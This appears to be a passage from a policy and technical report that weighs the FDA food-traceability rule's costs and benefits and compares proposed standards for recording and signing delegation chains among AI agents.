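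Firms would spend about $1.7 billion to get started, including $1.1 billion on equipment and software and $226 million on reading the rule and its accompanying explanation. The text is 219,000 words long and takes one person about 16 hours to read. After that, firms would spend $490 million a year, including $220 million to record deliveries and $185 million to run and maintain the equipment.

The table shows the FDA's averages for small firms. The yearly cost includes a share of the starting cost.

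| Type of small firm | Starting cost | Cost per year | Share of revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce farm (other than sprouts) | $2,975 | $849 | 0.38% |
| Sprout grower | $11,122 | $4,295 | 0.79% |
| Egg farm | $13,172 | $3,801 | 0.12% |
| Fishing or fish farming | $17,496 | $3,941 | 0.75% |
| Manufacturer | $18,780 | $4,625 | 0.06% |
| Distributor or warehouse | $30,609 | $8,027 | 0.10% |
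| Shop | $693 | $402 | 0.02% |
| Restaurant | $704 | $180 | 0.02% |

Distributors and warehouses would account for about 81% of the initial spending on equipment, even though the lot code lets investigators skip them. But growers and fishing businesses would spend the largest share of their revenue. A small produce farm would pay about a tenth as much as a small distributor, but that would be almost four times as large a share of its revenue.

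Each shop or restaurant pays little, but there are many of them. The FDA considered exempting those that sell less than $1 million of food a year, which would have added another 177,444 establishments to the exemption. It estimated that this would save $62 million a year and lose $19 million in health benefits. The FDA assumed that these businesses account for illnesses in proportion to their sales, and it warned that it might have underestimated the loss.

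### From $63 million to $2.3 billion

The FDA's range for the yearly cost is wide because the agency multiplied one uncertain number by another. For small distributors, the high estimate is 30 times the low one, though neither rests on absurd assumptions. The low estimate assumes that 15% of 14,053 sites each spend $10,000 on equipment, for a total of $21 million. The high estimate assumes that 70% of them each spend $65,000, for a total of $639 million.

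Large distributors account for most of the high estimate. In its main estimate, the FDA assumes that half of their 6,224 sites spend $200,800 each. In its high estimate, it assumes that 55% spend $1 million each. That difference alone adds $2.8 billion to the high estimate for equipment.

These figures came from a panel of industry experts, some of whom included equipment that firms would have replaced anyway. The FDA counted all the equipment as a cost of the rule and acknowledged that this probably made its equipment estimate too high. Either end of the range is also unlikely, because it would require all the low guesses or all the high guesses to be right.

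### From 35 days to six

The FDA weighed these costs against an estimated $780 million a year in health benefits (range $59 million to $2.2 billion). Narrower recalls would save another $575 million (range $233 million to $1.8 billion).

The health estimate depends on the 83% cut in traceback time, from 35 days to six. The 35 days is a measured average from 23 past outbreaks, in which traceback took from about zero to 84 days. The six days is a judgement by the FDA's outbreak investigators, who thought they could usually find a common source in five to seven days if they had lot codes.

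Its best example is a 2019 outbreak of E. coli in romaine lettuce. One patient still had the packaging, and investigators used its lot code to identify the farms within 24 hours. Where they had no lot codes, they needed 29 days. If the traceback takes 35 days without codes and six with them, the investigation in the earlier illustration shrinks from 67 days to 38, a much larger reduction than the 12 days calculated there.

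The FDA then examined 21 outbreaks to estimate how many illnesses instant tracing would have prevented. The share ranged from none, in a 2010 outbreak from romaine, to 63%, in a 2019 Listeria outbreak from hard-boiled eggs. Among the ten Salmonella outbreaks, the average was 24%. The average gave each outbreak equal weight, so one with six patients counted as much as the 2010 egg outbreak, which had 3,578. Instant tracing would have prevented only 3% of the illnesses in that egg outbreak.

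The highest Salmonella figure, 55%, comes from the 2008 outbreak in which investigators first blamed tomatoes instead of peppers. Instant tracing would probably have prevented that many illnesses only if it had also exposed the mistake. Excluding this outbreak lowers the Salmonella average to 21%, so the result doesn't depend much on it.

A far more important assumption is that tracing would prevent the same proportion of illnesses from unidentified or poorly understood causes as from the known pathogens the FDA studied. Those causes account for 80% of the roughly 108,000 illnesses a year that the FDA estimated instant tracing could prevent, and the known pathogens for only 21,600. The assumption is hard to believe, since investigators usually discover an outbreak by matching the germs found in different patients. For comparison, GAO's *FDA Should Finalize Plans to Implement Its Rule* (2024)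 cites CDC figures showing 2,028 illnesses in outbreaks linked to leafy greens over eight years. Official counts miss many illnesses, but the FDA had already adjusted for undiagnosed and unreported cases before it added the unidentified causes.

Excluding the unidentified causes lowers the health benefit from $780 million a year to about $156 million, well below the rule's cost. The rule's benefits then cover its cost only if the recall savings are real.

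Those savings come from avoiding warnings that cover a whole kind of food. Studies cited by the FDA estimate that the 2018 romaine warning cost society $320–400 million and the 2008 tomato warning about $330 million. In the romaine case, growers who sold on the open market lost $750,000, while growers with contracts gained $690,000. Grocery retailers lost almost $30 million. If better records had narrowed the warning, much of the saving would have gone to businesses that had sold nothing contaminated.

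However, the FDA was unsure how many firms a typical warning affects, and its estimate depends heavily on that number. It also cautioned that one contamination event might lead to a broad recall or to preventable illnesses but not both, so adding the two benefits together may overstate the total.

### The price of waiting until 2028

In 2025 the FDA estimated that a 30-month delay would lose about $112 million a year in benefits and save $73 million a year in costs, in 2024 dollars at a 7% discount rate over 20 years. Based on these figures, the delay would cause a net loss of about $39 million a year.

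The $112 million appears to cover only health benefits, because the totals behind it match the 2022 health estimate adjusted for inflation. Including recall savings would make the delay look worse. But if 80% of the health benefit is doubtful, the loss falls to about $22 million and the delay looks worthwhile, unless the recall savings make up the difference.

The FDA also assumed that every firm would have complied by January 2026, although it proposed the delay because many were not ready. It pointed out that if one firm fails to pass on the data, accurate information may not reach the shop or restaurant where a traceback begins. So if only some firms had been ready, the industry could have paid most of the costs while investigators got few of the benefits. The two ranges, $8–322 million for benefits and $5–308 million for costs, overlap almost completely, so the analysis gives only weak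 evidence against the delay.

### "Largely aspirational"

The White House budget office's file on the rule includes an objection from Andrew Langer, who directs the Center for Regulatory Freedom at the CPAC Foundation, a conservative US group. *Comments on the US Food and Drug Administration's Agency Information Request* (Langer, 2026) calls the claimed benefits "largely aspirational" and argues that the FDA has never tested them against outbreak outcomes. Langer says the FDA has not shown which data speed up a traceback, or how much they add to the invoices and shipping papers that firms already keep. Langer also expects large firms to absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and asks for pilots before the FDA imposes the full requirements.

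Parts of this are wrong. Langer writes that the FDA has not quantified the benefits and does not claim to reduce illness, but the 2022 analysis quantifies the benefits and claims a reduction in illness. Langer also says the requirements lack meaningful exemptions or distinctions by risk, but the lot-code rule covers only listed foods and exempts many small businesses.

The FDA replied in June in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2026). It argued that Congress had required the records and that they would help it find contaminated food faster, but it gave no data on outcomes. It could have cited the 2019 romaine outbreak, where traces with and without codes can be compared within the same outbreak. That is better evidence than anything in the reply, but it comes from one outbreak, and the fast trace began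 with a package, which investigators rarely have.

Langer's demand for proof from past outbreaks can't be fully met, because the FDA has never enforced the rule. The demand for pilots is reasonable, and the pilots House appropriators have requested could replace the six-day guess with a measurement.

### Numbering every pack

A drug manufacturer that numbers packs needs equipment to print and record the numbers, and a pharmacy needs a way to read them. The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive makes manufacturers pay for the databases, but pharmacies still need scanners and software. In the United States, firms run their own systems and exchange the data, so there is no single shared database to pay for.

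Much of this cost doesn't depend on how many packs a pharmacy buys. Suppose, for illustration, that a tracing system costs $5,000 a year. A pharmacy that buys 200,000 packs pays 2.5 cents a pack, while one that buys 20,000 pays 25 cents. The unfinished US study of small pharmacies is supposed to establish, among other things, whether they can afford the necessary equipment. Meanwhile, the FDA's exemption spares these pharmacies much of the cost but leaves their purchases harder to trace.

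Correcting errors also takes time. The wholesaler in the earlier example had faulty data for 1,500 of the 100,000 packs it receives each day. If staff needed five minutes to sort out each pack, they would spend 125 hours a day doing so. The real figure could be much lower, since one missing file can affect hundreds of packs and staff can fix them all at once.

### Suppliers, customers and prices

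Tracing can cost a firm money by revealing whom it buys from. Suppose a distributor sells 10,000 boxes of lettuce a year to a restaurant chain. The chain learns the packer's name, asks the packer for a quote, and uses it to bargain the distributor down by $1 a box. The distributor loses $10,000 a year, more than the $8,027 the FDA expects a small distributor to spend complying with the rule.

The lot-code rule requires firms to record quantities, dates and the number of a related document, such as an invoice, but not prices. One firm's records reveal little to its competitors, but anyone who could read every firm's records would know who supplies whom and in what quantities.

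| Design | Who does most of the work | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-hop records | Every firm, for its own trades | Nothing new to trading partners |
| Pedigree | Every firm, with a longer record at each hop | A firm's suppliers, to everyone after it |
| Linked records | Firms in the middle, which must preserve the identifier | Who assigned the identifier, unless the firm hides it |
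| Central ledger | Every firm, plus whoever runs the database | Every firm's customers and volumes, to the operator |
| End-point check | The firms at the two ends | Little about the trade between them |

Requiring longer traces can also shut out suppliers. The FDA's proposed rule would have made sprout growers trace mung bean seeds back to individual farms. One commenter warned that almost no imported seed could comply and that the US market for mung bean sprouts would virtually disappear. In the final rule, the FDA required details of the seed's grower only where they are available, so some traces may end before they reach a farm.

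### Why firms trace without being told to

Many firms pay for tracing voluntarily. Golan and colleagues found that they do so mainly to manage supplies, to control safety and quality, and to sell foods with qualities that customers can't see, such as fair wages for coffee growers. Each of these can increase a firm's profits. According to the FDA's 2022 analysis, members of a California leafy-greens safety agreement spend $80–91 million a year on meeting its standards, including 20–45% on tracing.

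Golan and colleagues therefore see differences in traceability between industries as a sign of efficiency. Tracing grain back to the grain elevator, where buyers check its quality, may be enough if identifying the exact farm would cost more than it is worth. A uniform mandate could make firms replace systems that already work or run a second system alongside them. The government could instead set a time limit for mock recalls and let firms decide how to meet it, increase the penalties for selling unsafe food, or improve its monitoring of illness, which no firm has a reason to pay for.

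Their interviews may have favoured better-run firms, as they acknowledge. In the Inspector General's later test, staff could trace only five of 40 products through every stage. Both findings can be true, because a firm may know where a box is in its warehouse but keep no records that help an investigator link it to another firm's delivery.

The FDA's economists used a similar argument to question their own estimate of recall savings. If firms already bore the full cost of overly broad recalls, they would buy better tracing whenever it saved more than it cost. Since they haven't bought it, the rule's recall savings should be smaller than its costs. But a firm can't protect itself by buying better tracing when the FDA warns people about a whole kind of food. A tomato grower with perfect records still lost sales in 2008, because the warning didn't depend on that grower's records alone. Each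 firm therefore has too little reason to invest in tracing, even if all of them would gain from investing together.

Liability gives firms another reason to care about tracing. In *Traceability, Liability and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality*, Pouliot and Sumner (2008) modelled a chain of farms, marketers and consumers in which either a farm or a marketer can make the food unsafe. Better tracing raises these firms' expected liability costs, which gives them a reason to supply safer food. It can also shift some of the cost from the firm that sold the food to the farm that contaminated it.

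Suppose a farm could spend $5,000 a year on cleaner equipment and cut its annual chance of causing $1 million in harm from 2% to 1%. The equipment would prevent $10,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if victims can trace the harm to the farm only 30% of the time, the farm expects to save $3,000 in claims and has no financial reason to buy it. If victims can trace the harm 90% of the time, the farm expects to save $9,000 and buys the equipment.

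Pouliot and Sumner also found that poor tracing between consumers and marketers weakens the farm's incentive. In the example, suppose a shop can identify the farm 90% of the time, but patients can identify the shop only half the time. The farm then faces a claim 45% of the time and expects to save $4,500, which is less than the equipment costs, even though the records between the farm and the shop are good.

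In their model, food also becomes less safe as the number of farms and marketers grows, which is a problem for the bag of flour made from a hundred farms' wheat. If the trace ends at the grain store, the store may have to pay for the harm, while the farm that caused it has little financial reason to be more careful next season.

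## When AI agents delegate, what does each party see of the chain?

An AI agent usually has to present a token before another service will work for it, whereas a distributor can ship lettuce without showing anyone where it came from. The token can also carry a record of the chain, so what each party sees depends mostly on what the token contains.

In the travel booking, the assistant could pass the request to the planning agent using A2A, a protocol for communication between agents from different makers. The planning agent could look up fares using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Permission comes from OAuth, the system behind the screen where you allow an app to read your calendar. A program called an authorization server checks who is requesting access and issues a signed token that other services accept.

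Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources on how to identify AI agents. They found that A2A leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols, and that MCP omits identity by design, although it now supports OAuth. OAuth handles one delegation well but has no agreed way to follow a task through several delegations. According to figures in the review, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. A shared key doesn't identify which agent called a service.

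### Hiding the intermediary or naming it

Suppose the booking agent asks the payment service to charge the woman's card. It could present either of these tokens, simplified here:

- `{"sub": "woman", "aud": "payment service"}`
- `{"sub": "woman", "aud": "payment service", "act": {"sub": "booking agent"}}`

The outer "sub" (subject) identifies the person the agent is acting for, "aud" (audience) identifies the service that should accept the token, and "act" (actor) identifies whoever is using the token.

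*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls the first arrangement impersonation and the second delegation. With impersonation, the payment service can't distinguish the booking agent from the woman. If she disputes the charge, the payment service's log will make it look as if she made the payment herself. The authorization server may have information that an agent was involved, but the standard doesn't require any party to have it. The standard also lets the server decide which kind of token to issue.

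### Three tokens for one flight

An agent can't normally use the token it received to call the next service, because that token is meant for the agent itself. RFC 8693 describes how the agent exchanges it for a new one. Below, A is the assistant, B is the planning agent, C is the booking agent and D is the payment service.

1. A has the woman's permission and gets a token for B: `{"sub": "woman", "aud": "B", "act": {"sub": "A"}}`. It presents the token when it gives B the task.
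2. B sends this token to the authorization server, proves its own identity and says that it wants to call C. The server checks all this and issues `{"sub": "woman", "aud": "C", "act": {"sub": "B", "act": {"sub": "A"}}}`.
3. C does the same and gets a token for D: `{"sub": "woman", "aud": "D", "act": {"sub": "C", "act": {"sub": "B", "act": {"sub": "A"}}}}`.
4. D checks the token and charges the card. Since D calls nobody else, it never appears as an actor.

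The outermost "act" names the current actor, C, and the ones nested inside it name the earlier actors, so D receives a list of everyone who acted before it. But when D decides whether to accept the request, the standard allows it to consider only C and the token's main details, such as the subject. A and B are "informational only". D may log that B planned the trip, but it may not refuse the payment for that reason.

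This restriction makes sense because RFC 8693 doesn't specify how servers must build or preserve the list. One server might record every agent and another only the latest, and D couldn't reliably tell which kind of server it was dealing with.

The standard also links the tokens only loosely, so if the woman withdraws A's permission after C has received its token, C's token may keep working until it expires. Short lifetimes limit the problem, and one token in the standard's examples lasts a minute.

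### Six ways to show the chain

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka, proposes rules for the list of actors. It defines six "profiles", and the first agent chooses one for the whole job.

The profiles combine two choices. One is how much of the list the next party sees:

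- **Full disclosure** shows every agent that has acted so far.
- **Subset disclosure** shows the names that the authorization server selects, in their original order. The server can also leave out the list altogether.
- **Actor-only disclosure** shows only the agent that is making the request.

Profiles also differ in who vouches for the list. In a "declared" profile, everyone relies on the server to report it accurately, while in a "verified" profile each agent also signs a proof of its part in the chain.

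Under all six profiles, every token carries a workflow number that the server generates at random when the job begins. The number contains at least 122 random bits, so accidental duplicates, which can occur with food packers' lot codes, are very unlikely. For n workflows, the chance that any two share a number is about n²/2¹²³, or about one in ten trillion for a trillion workflows.

In the verified profiles, an agent's proof covers the workflow number, the subject, the next recipient, the agents it was allowed to see and its own name. The server then computes a fingerprint of the chain so far. Leaving out some fixed details, the formula is

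fₙ = H(fₙ₋₁, H(pₙ))

where pₙ is the nth agent's proof, f₀ is a random starting value, and H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. If somebody changes B's proof afterwards, it no longer matches the fingerprint in B's token or any later one. The fingerprint doesn't contain names, so an auditor still needs the signed proofs to find out who took part. The signatures also help only if nobody has stolen the agents' keys.

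The table shows what each party would see after C calls D, assuming that the server and the agents keep their records.

| Profile | D | The principal | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, declared | A, B and C | A | A, B and C, on the server's word |
| Full, verified | A, B and C | A | A, B and C, each of which signed the whole path up to itself |
| Subset, declared | The names the server selects, if any | A | The path in the server's records, on its word |
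| Subset, verified | The names the server selects, if any | A | The server's records, plus each agent's signature on the names it saw and its own |
| Actor-only, declared | C | A | The path in the server's records, on its word |
| Actor-only, verified | C | A | The server's records, plus signed proofs from A, from B (naming A and B) and from C (naming B and C) |

The principal sees only her own assistant under every profile, because the list starts empty with her and grows as the task moves away. She is also the person who might get the wrong ticket. In a food supply chain, the pedigree grows in the same direction, but the person who might fall ill is the shopper at the end, where the pedigree is longest.

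A recipient can optionally send back a signed acknowledgment that it has accepted the task, so D could send one to C. The woman would see it only if someone passed it back to her, which the draft leaves to each deployment. The acknowledgment also doesn't show that D charged the right amount.

### What the authorization server keeps

An actor-only token hides A and B from D, but not from the authorization server that issued all three tokens. For the verified profiles, Prasad and colleagues expect the server to record each agent's identity, its signed proof, the old and new tokens, the next recipient and the time. If it does, an auditor can look up the path by workflow number.

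These records matter because the draft recommends that tokens last only one to ten minutes. It suggests keeping the records for at least as long as the longest-lived token, plus an audit period that each deployment chooses. It sets no minimum for that period, so a server could delete its records after a week and still follow the advice.

Most of the designs used for food and medicines reappear in these profiles. A full-disclosure token is a pedigree, like the sales history that used to accompany US medicines. With actor-only disclosure, D has only an adjacent-hop record, but the server has something close to Turkey's central ledger. Like that ledger, the server can block a step, for example by refusing B a new token if the old one wasn't meant for B.

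The verified actor-only profile can also work as linked records, like those for US medicines. C's proof names B and C, and B's proof names A and B, so an auditor can join the two and use the workflow number and fingerprints to confirm that they belong together. If the agents keep copies of their own proofs, the auditor doesn't have to rely entirely on the server.

Subset disclosure is like the food distributor's practice of showing a packer's name only to the FDA. An impersonation token, which is not one of the six profiles, is closer to Europe's end-point check. It lets the payment service confirm that the woman's permission is valid but gives it no information about the agents in the middle.

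The server's ledger covers only the agents that use that server. Suppose D belongs to a bank that trusts only its own authorization server. C exchanges its token at the bank's server for a local one with the same workflow number. Under an actor-only profile, the bank's server receives information about C but not about A or B. Prasad and colleagues don't define a way for the first server to transfer the information it has hidden, so an auditor would have to get records from both servers and match them by workflow number.

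Investigators may also have trouble finding the workflow number. The draft puts it in the token, but the woman has only a ticket. If the booking agent doesn't store the number with the booking, investigators can't use the ticket to find it.

### A second branch that nobody mentions

Suppose the planning agent asks two booking agents, C and E, to buy the same plane ticket to make sure it gets one. The authorization server can issue each of them a separate token. Both agents buy the ticket, and the payment service receives two valid tokens, one listing A, B and C and the other listing A, B and E. Each list is correct, but neither shows the other purchase.

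The payment service might notice that both tokens have the same workflow number. But if E had sent the two tokens to different payment services, neither service would see the duplicate. The draft's most important limit is that a token proves one path but can't rule out a parallel one.

A server can prevent this duplicate by allowing only one onward delegation from each point in the chain. However, the draft has no standard way to tell D that the server follows this rule. The rule would also stop a planning agent from booking a flight and a hotel at the same time.

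Prasad and colleagues leave investigators to reconstruct the branches. They expect a server's records to show much of what happened, but don't guarantee they will show all of it. In the verified profiles, the proofs for both purchases contain the fingerprint from A's hop, so an auditor can see where the branches split. This links each delegation to its parent, which Mishra and Sharad thought a flat workflow number could not do.

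The draft has no rules for branches that join again. If the planning agent uses results from a flight agent and a hotel agent to book a taxi, the taxi company's token can follow only one of those paths, so the record would leave out the other agent.

### Why hide a hop?

Prasad and colleagues give the example of a bank that processes large payments. One service starts the payment, others check it for sanctions, fraud and spending limits, and another releases it. The fraud service needs to know that the sanctions service called it, but doesn't need a list of all the earlier steps. Giving every service the full list would expose the bank's internal controls for no benefit, so actor-only disclosure fits well.

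Companies may also want to protect their business relationships. The list in an agent chain travels with the task, so it reveals customers to suppliers, whereas a food pedigree reveals suppliers to customers. If an airline's agent sees which assistant and planning company sent the request, the airline could offer the woman her next trip directly. It could also quote higher prices to users of an expensive assistant.

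The list could reveal something private about the woman, for instance, if her assistant is designed for people with a particular illness. Removing the assistant's name helps, and the server can also replace the woman's name with an alias. But two services that compare their tokens can still tell from the workflow number that they worked on the same job.

Subset disclosure is less flexible than it appears. In the draft's example, a company is considering an acquisition, and the market-intelligence team, product-strategy reviewers, internal lawyers and antitrust counsel handle the review in turn before it reaches the chief executive. The people in the middle may not be allowed to know who else contributed, but the chief executive may need to know.

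The antitrust counsel receives the token before passing it to the chief executive and can read it, so the server must leave out any name the counsel isn't allowed to know. The token therefore can't give the chief executive the fuller list that the example calls for. The executive would have to get that list separately from the server, or wait for a way to encrypt it for a particular reader, which the draft leaves to future work.

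### When access depends on who came before

Hiding earlier actors fails when the next party must know about them before acting. In another of the draft's examples, an on-call engineer wants to make an emergency change to a safety-critical system. The incident commander approves it, then the security approver does, and the request reaches the deployment service. With actor-only disclosure, the deployment service would see only the security approver and couldn't check that the commander had agreed.

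The draft therefore requires the token to show earlier actors if access depends on them. It also lets the recipient grant or refuse access based on the names it sees. RFC 8693 forbids this for ordinary tokens, so a server that only fills in the nested "act" field can't support the deployment service's check.

Subset disclosure is enough if the recipient only has to confirm that somebody took part. For example, the server could show the deployment service the commander and the security approver while hiding the engineer. A recipient that has to confirm somebody did not take part needs the full list. If the payment service refuses jobs that a compromised planning agent has handled, it can't rely on a partial list to rule that agent out, because the server may have hidden the agent's name.

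The authorization server could also make the check itself, since it already sees the earlier hops in its own domain. It could refuse to issue a token for the deployment service until the commander has approved the change, or refuse any token for a job that the compromised agent has touched. The recipient would then need to trust the server's check but wouldn't need to see the list. Turkish pharmacists rely on the medicines ledger in much the same way.

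### What each agent was allowed to do

A list of actors doesn't record how the permission changed as it was passed on. In June 2026, engineers from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta proposed a more detailed record. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the "act" field to show who is acting now and adds a second list for people who later check the chain.

Each entry in this list names the agent that delegated the task and the agent that received it, and says when this happened. It can also include the permission that the first agent passed on, written as a policy that software can check. The permission may become narrower at each hop but never wider. For the Lisbon trip, the entries might contain these permissions:

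| Delegation | Permission |
|---|---|
| Assistant to planning agent | Book one return flight for 12–15 March, for up to €400 |
| Planning agent to booking agent | Buy one return ticket for 19–22 March, for up to €310 |

The lower price limit is allowed, but the new dates are not, because the planning agent never had permission to book them. If the policy includes the dates, the authorization server should refuse the second delegation before anyone buys the wrong ticket. The server won't detect the mistake if the policy is only "book a flight for up to €400".

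The permissions are the main advantage of Liu and colleagues' record over a list of names, but they are optional. A basic version can contain little more than names, times and the server's signature. The draft recommends that the delegating agent also sign each entry, but allows deployments to skip this if they are willing to rely on the server alone. Prasad and colleagues offer a similar choice between declared and verified profiles.

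Liu and colleagues also give the principal a chance to see part of the chain. The authorization server can pause a delegation and ask the woman to approve it, for example because the receiving agent is new, the task is risky or the request is going to another organisation. She would then learn about that hop before it happens. But in a long chain, she might get so many requests that she approves them without reading them. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that a proposal from the OpenID Foundation, which also relies on human consent, can keep up with autonomous agents.

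Each entry has to name both agents, so the record shows the line of delegation and the permissions that went with it. This record would suit the emergency change better than the bank's payments, where the aim was to avoid showing every service the whole chain. Like Prasad and colleagues' proposal, it follows a single line of delegations and doesn't cover branches that meet again at the same agent.

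### Drafts that keep expiring

Both proposals are drafts rather than standards. They were posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, and such drafts expire within six months unless somebody replaces them.

The actor-chain proposal by Prasad and colleagues has changed quickly. It had five profiles in March 2026 and six by late April. By the time the April version expired on 27 October, they had moved the work from an IETF group on digital credentials to the one responsible for OAuth. Their June version expires on 17 December 2026, and Liu and colleagues' draft expires on 8 December. Both were posted as individual submissions, which don't need a working group's support.

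They also face competing proposals. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025) proposed a token that documents the path from the user through an application to an AI agent, with the user's explicit consent. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) set out a common way to use the "act" field in several kinds of token. The April version, which expired on 1 November, left each deployment to decide who may act for whom. A related draft would have each visible actor sign its own hop.

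The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also started work on agent identity. By April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues, its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had launched an initiative on agent standards in February.

Prasad and colleagues say that ordinary token exchange can be enough, without a new standard, if all the agents use one authorization server, each service needs to check only its immediate caller, and nobody will have to prove later who took part. The travel booking doesn't meet these conditions, because the assistant, the planning agent, the booking agent and the payment service may all belong to different companies.

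## Can a signed record of the delegation chain be trusted?

A list of agents is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. The dealers in counterfeit HIV medicines, for example, wrote a respected distributor's name into their papers. Most recent proposals for agents try to prevent false entries like this with two standard cryptographic tools.

The actor-chain proposal uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of texts. Changing one letter of a text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

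A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a text with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made from exactly this text with that private key.

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Lifei Liu and Haoran Yu use these tools to make two kinds of record. The first is a receipt for each output. The runtime, the software that hosts an agent, hashes the output and signs the hash, so the agent never holds the signing key. The second is a record of each delegation, and they compare three ways of building it.

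### Three ways to link the records

In a signed linked list, each record contains a hash of the record before it:

prev_hash = SHA256(canonical_json(parent))

Here "parent" is the record of the agent that delegated the task. The function canonical_json writes this record out in a fixed order, so that everyone hashes the same text, and SHA256, a common hash function, computes the hash. The company that runs the receiving agent, or "child", signs the new record, which includes this hash.

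Take the assistant A, the planning agent B and the booking agent C. Suppose A's record has the hash 3f9 (real ones are much longer). B's record contains 3f9 and has the hash a72, and C's record contains a72. Someone could try to remove B's record or move it:

- **Removing B's record.** C's record still contains a72, but the record before it is now A's, with the hash 3f9. Making the two match would mean changing C's record, which requires C's key.
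- **Moving B's record to another job.** The record before it now has a different hash, such as 51c, but B's record still contains 3f9.

Signatures alone would not reveal a missing record. If agents A, B and C signed separate records with no links between them, A's and C's signatures would remain valid after someone deleted B's record.

Each record also contains its position in the chain, which helps a verifier notice if the earliest records are missing. It doesn't help if the last record is missing, because A's and B's records look like a complete chain of two. An auditor who has the ticket could still notice the missing record, since the ticket wouldn't match B's output receipt.

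The second design replaces the link with a Merkle root, a single hash that covers all the records so far. A program hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. In a chain of eight records, three extra hashes are enough to prove that a record is in the chain without showing the other seven. This is useful for checking part of a chain, but Liu and Yu's verifier checks all of it.

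In the third design, a co-signed graph, both companies sign every delegation between them. B's and C's companies sign the same text:

text = (label, H(B's record), C's record without its signatures)

The label prevents anyone from reusing the signatures for another purpose. If one company runs both agents, its own signature is enough.

### When a thief has the key

Suppose a thief steals C's key and uses it to buy tickets that nobody ordered. To make a purchase look legitimate, the thief claims that a well-known travel company's planning agent delegated it.

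With a linked list, the thief needs only a copy of one of that agent's records. The thief hashes it, puts the hash in a new record and signs the new record with C's key. The verifier accepts the new record because the design doesn't require the travel company's signature. The Merkle version fails in the same way. With the co-signed graph, the verifier rejects the claim because the travel company's signature on this delegation is missing.

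Liu and Yu also work out what happens when other keys are stolen:

| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Linked list or Merkle | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's | Claim that an uninvolved company delegated to C | Accepted | Rejected |
| B's | Rewrite B's record after C has linked to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| A company that runs all the later agents | Rewrite the end of the chain | Accepted | Accepted |
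| B's and C's | Invent a delegation from B to C | Accepted | Accepted |

The extra protection comes from two adjacent parties confirming the same handover. Nobody else in the chain has to see or sign it. Turkey's medicines ledger relies on a similar check, in which the buyer confirms the delivery the seller reported.

The drawback is that B's company has to be online to sign when B delegates to C. If it refuses or doesn't answer in time, the delegation fails.

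### The cost in milliseconds

Liu and Yu first tested their software on 27,000 chains they had deliberately damaged, and it rejected all of them. Because they chose the kinds of damage themselves, this shows only that the software works as designed.

On a laptop, the ancestry checks took 24.3 microseconds per hop for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle version and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. These times exclude checking each record's main signature and output receipt.

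They then timed a complete task. One agent found another through A2A, the second agent fetched some evidence through MCP, and a language model on the same computer wrote the answer. Each version ran 30 times:

| Version | Average time | Size of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 770.8 ms | None |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes |

The co-signed version took 5.5% longer than the version without evidence. But the linked list took even longer despite doing less work, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains part of the difference. The direct measurements are more informative. Issuing the co-signed evidence took 11.6 milliseconds and checking it took 16.7, compared with 681.3 for the language model.

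In a third test, the two signers and a coordinator ran on separate machines in three Amazon cloud zones. All 1,000 valid chains passed. Issuing the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0.

The cloud timings leave out encrypted connections, the services companies use to protect their keys, and the language model. The laptop test used no network between companies. If B's company is on another continent, waiting for its signature could easily take longer than all the computing. Even so, signed records cost far less than food records, which each take 27 cents' worth of labour. A signed record takes up about 2,100 bytes, so three billion would fit on one large hard drive.

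### What the signatures depend on

The co-signed graph works only if the runtime signs exactly what the agent released. A dishonest company could alter its runtime to sign something else, and the receipt would still look valid. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting each agent's key with the kernel, the core of the operating system. That should stop a manipulated agent from misusing the key, but it probably wouldn't stop the company that controls the machine. The paper describes a design and leaves performance tests for later.

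Somebody must also decide whose keys to accept. Liu and Yu assume a registry that admits only authorized companies. If anyone could register, an attacker could set up a fake planning company and have it co-sign whatever the attacker's booking agent does.

The scheme also assumes that the two parties to a delegation don't collude. If B's and C's companies both sign a delegation that never happened, the verifier will accept it.

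### One signer for every hop

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP), in which a token records who authorized a task, what that person asked for and what limits they set. An issuer, such as the company behind the person's assistant, signs this part. Every agent that handles the task then adds a hop with its name, the time and a summary of what it is doing.

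The signature on each hop covers everything before it:

σₙ = Sign(σ₀, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁, hₙ)

Here σ₀ is the issuer's first signature, h₁ to hₙ₋₁ are the earlier hops with their signatures, and hₙ is the new hop. If someone changes an earlier hop, that hop's signature and all later ones fail. Dalugoda estimates that checking a ten-hop chain takes less than 2 milliseconds and that the token is 4 to 8 kilobytes.

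A verifier can check the record's integrity offline with just the issuer's public key, because the issuer's key signs every hop. The signature on C's hop therefore shows that the issuer recorded it, but not that C did. In the travel booking, the assistant's company would vouch for agents run by companies it may never have dealt with, and anyone who stole its key could invent the entire chain. HDP covers every hop, but only the issuer signs, while in the co-signed graph two parties sign each handover between companies. Dalugoda planned to give agents their own keys in the next version.

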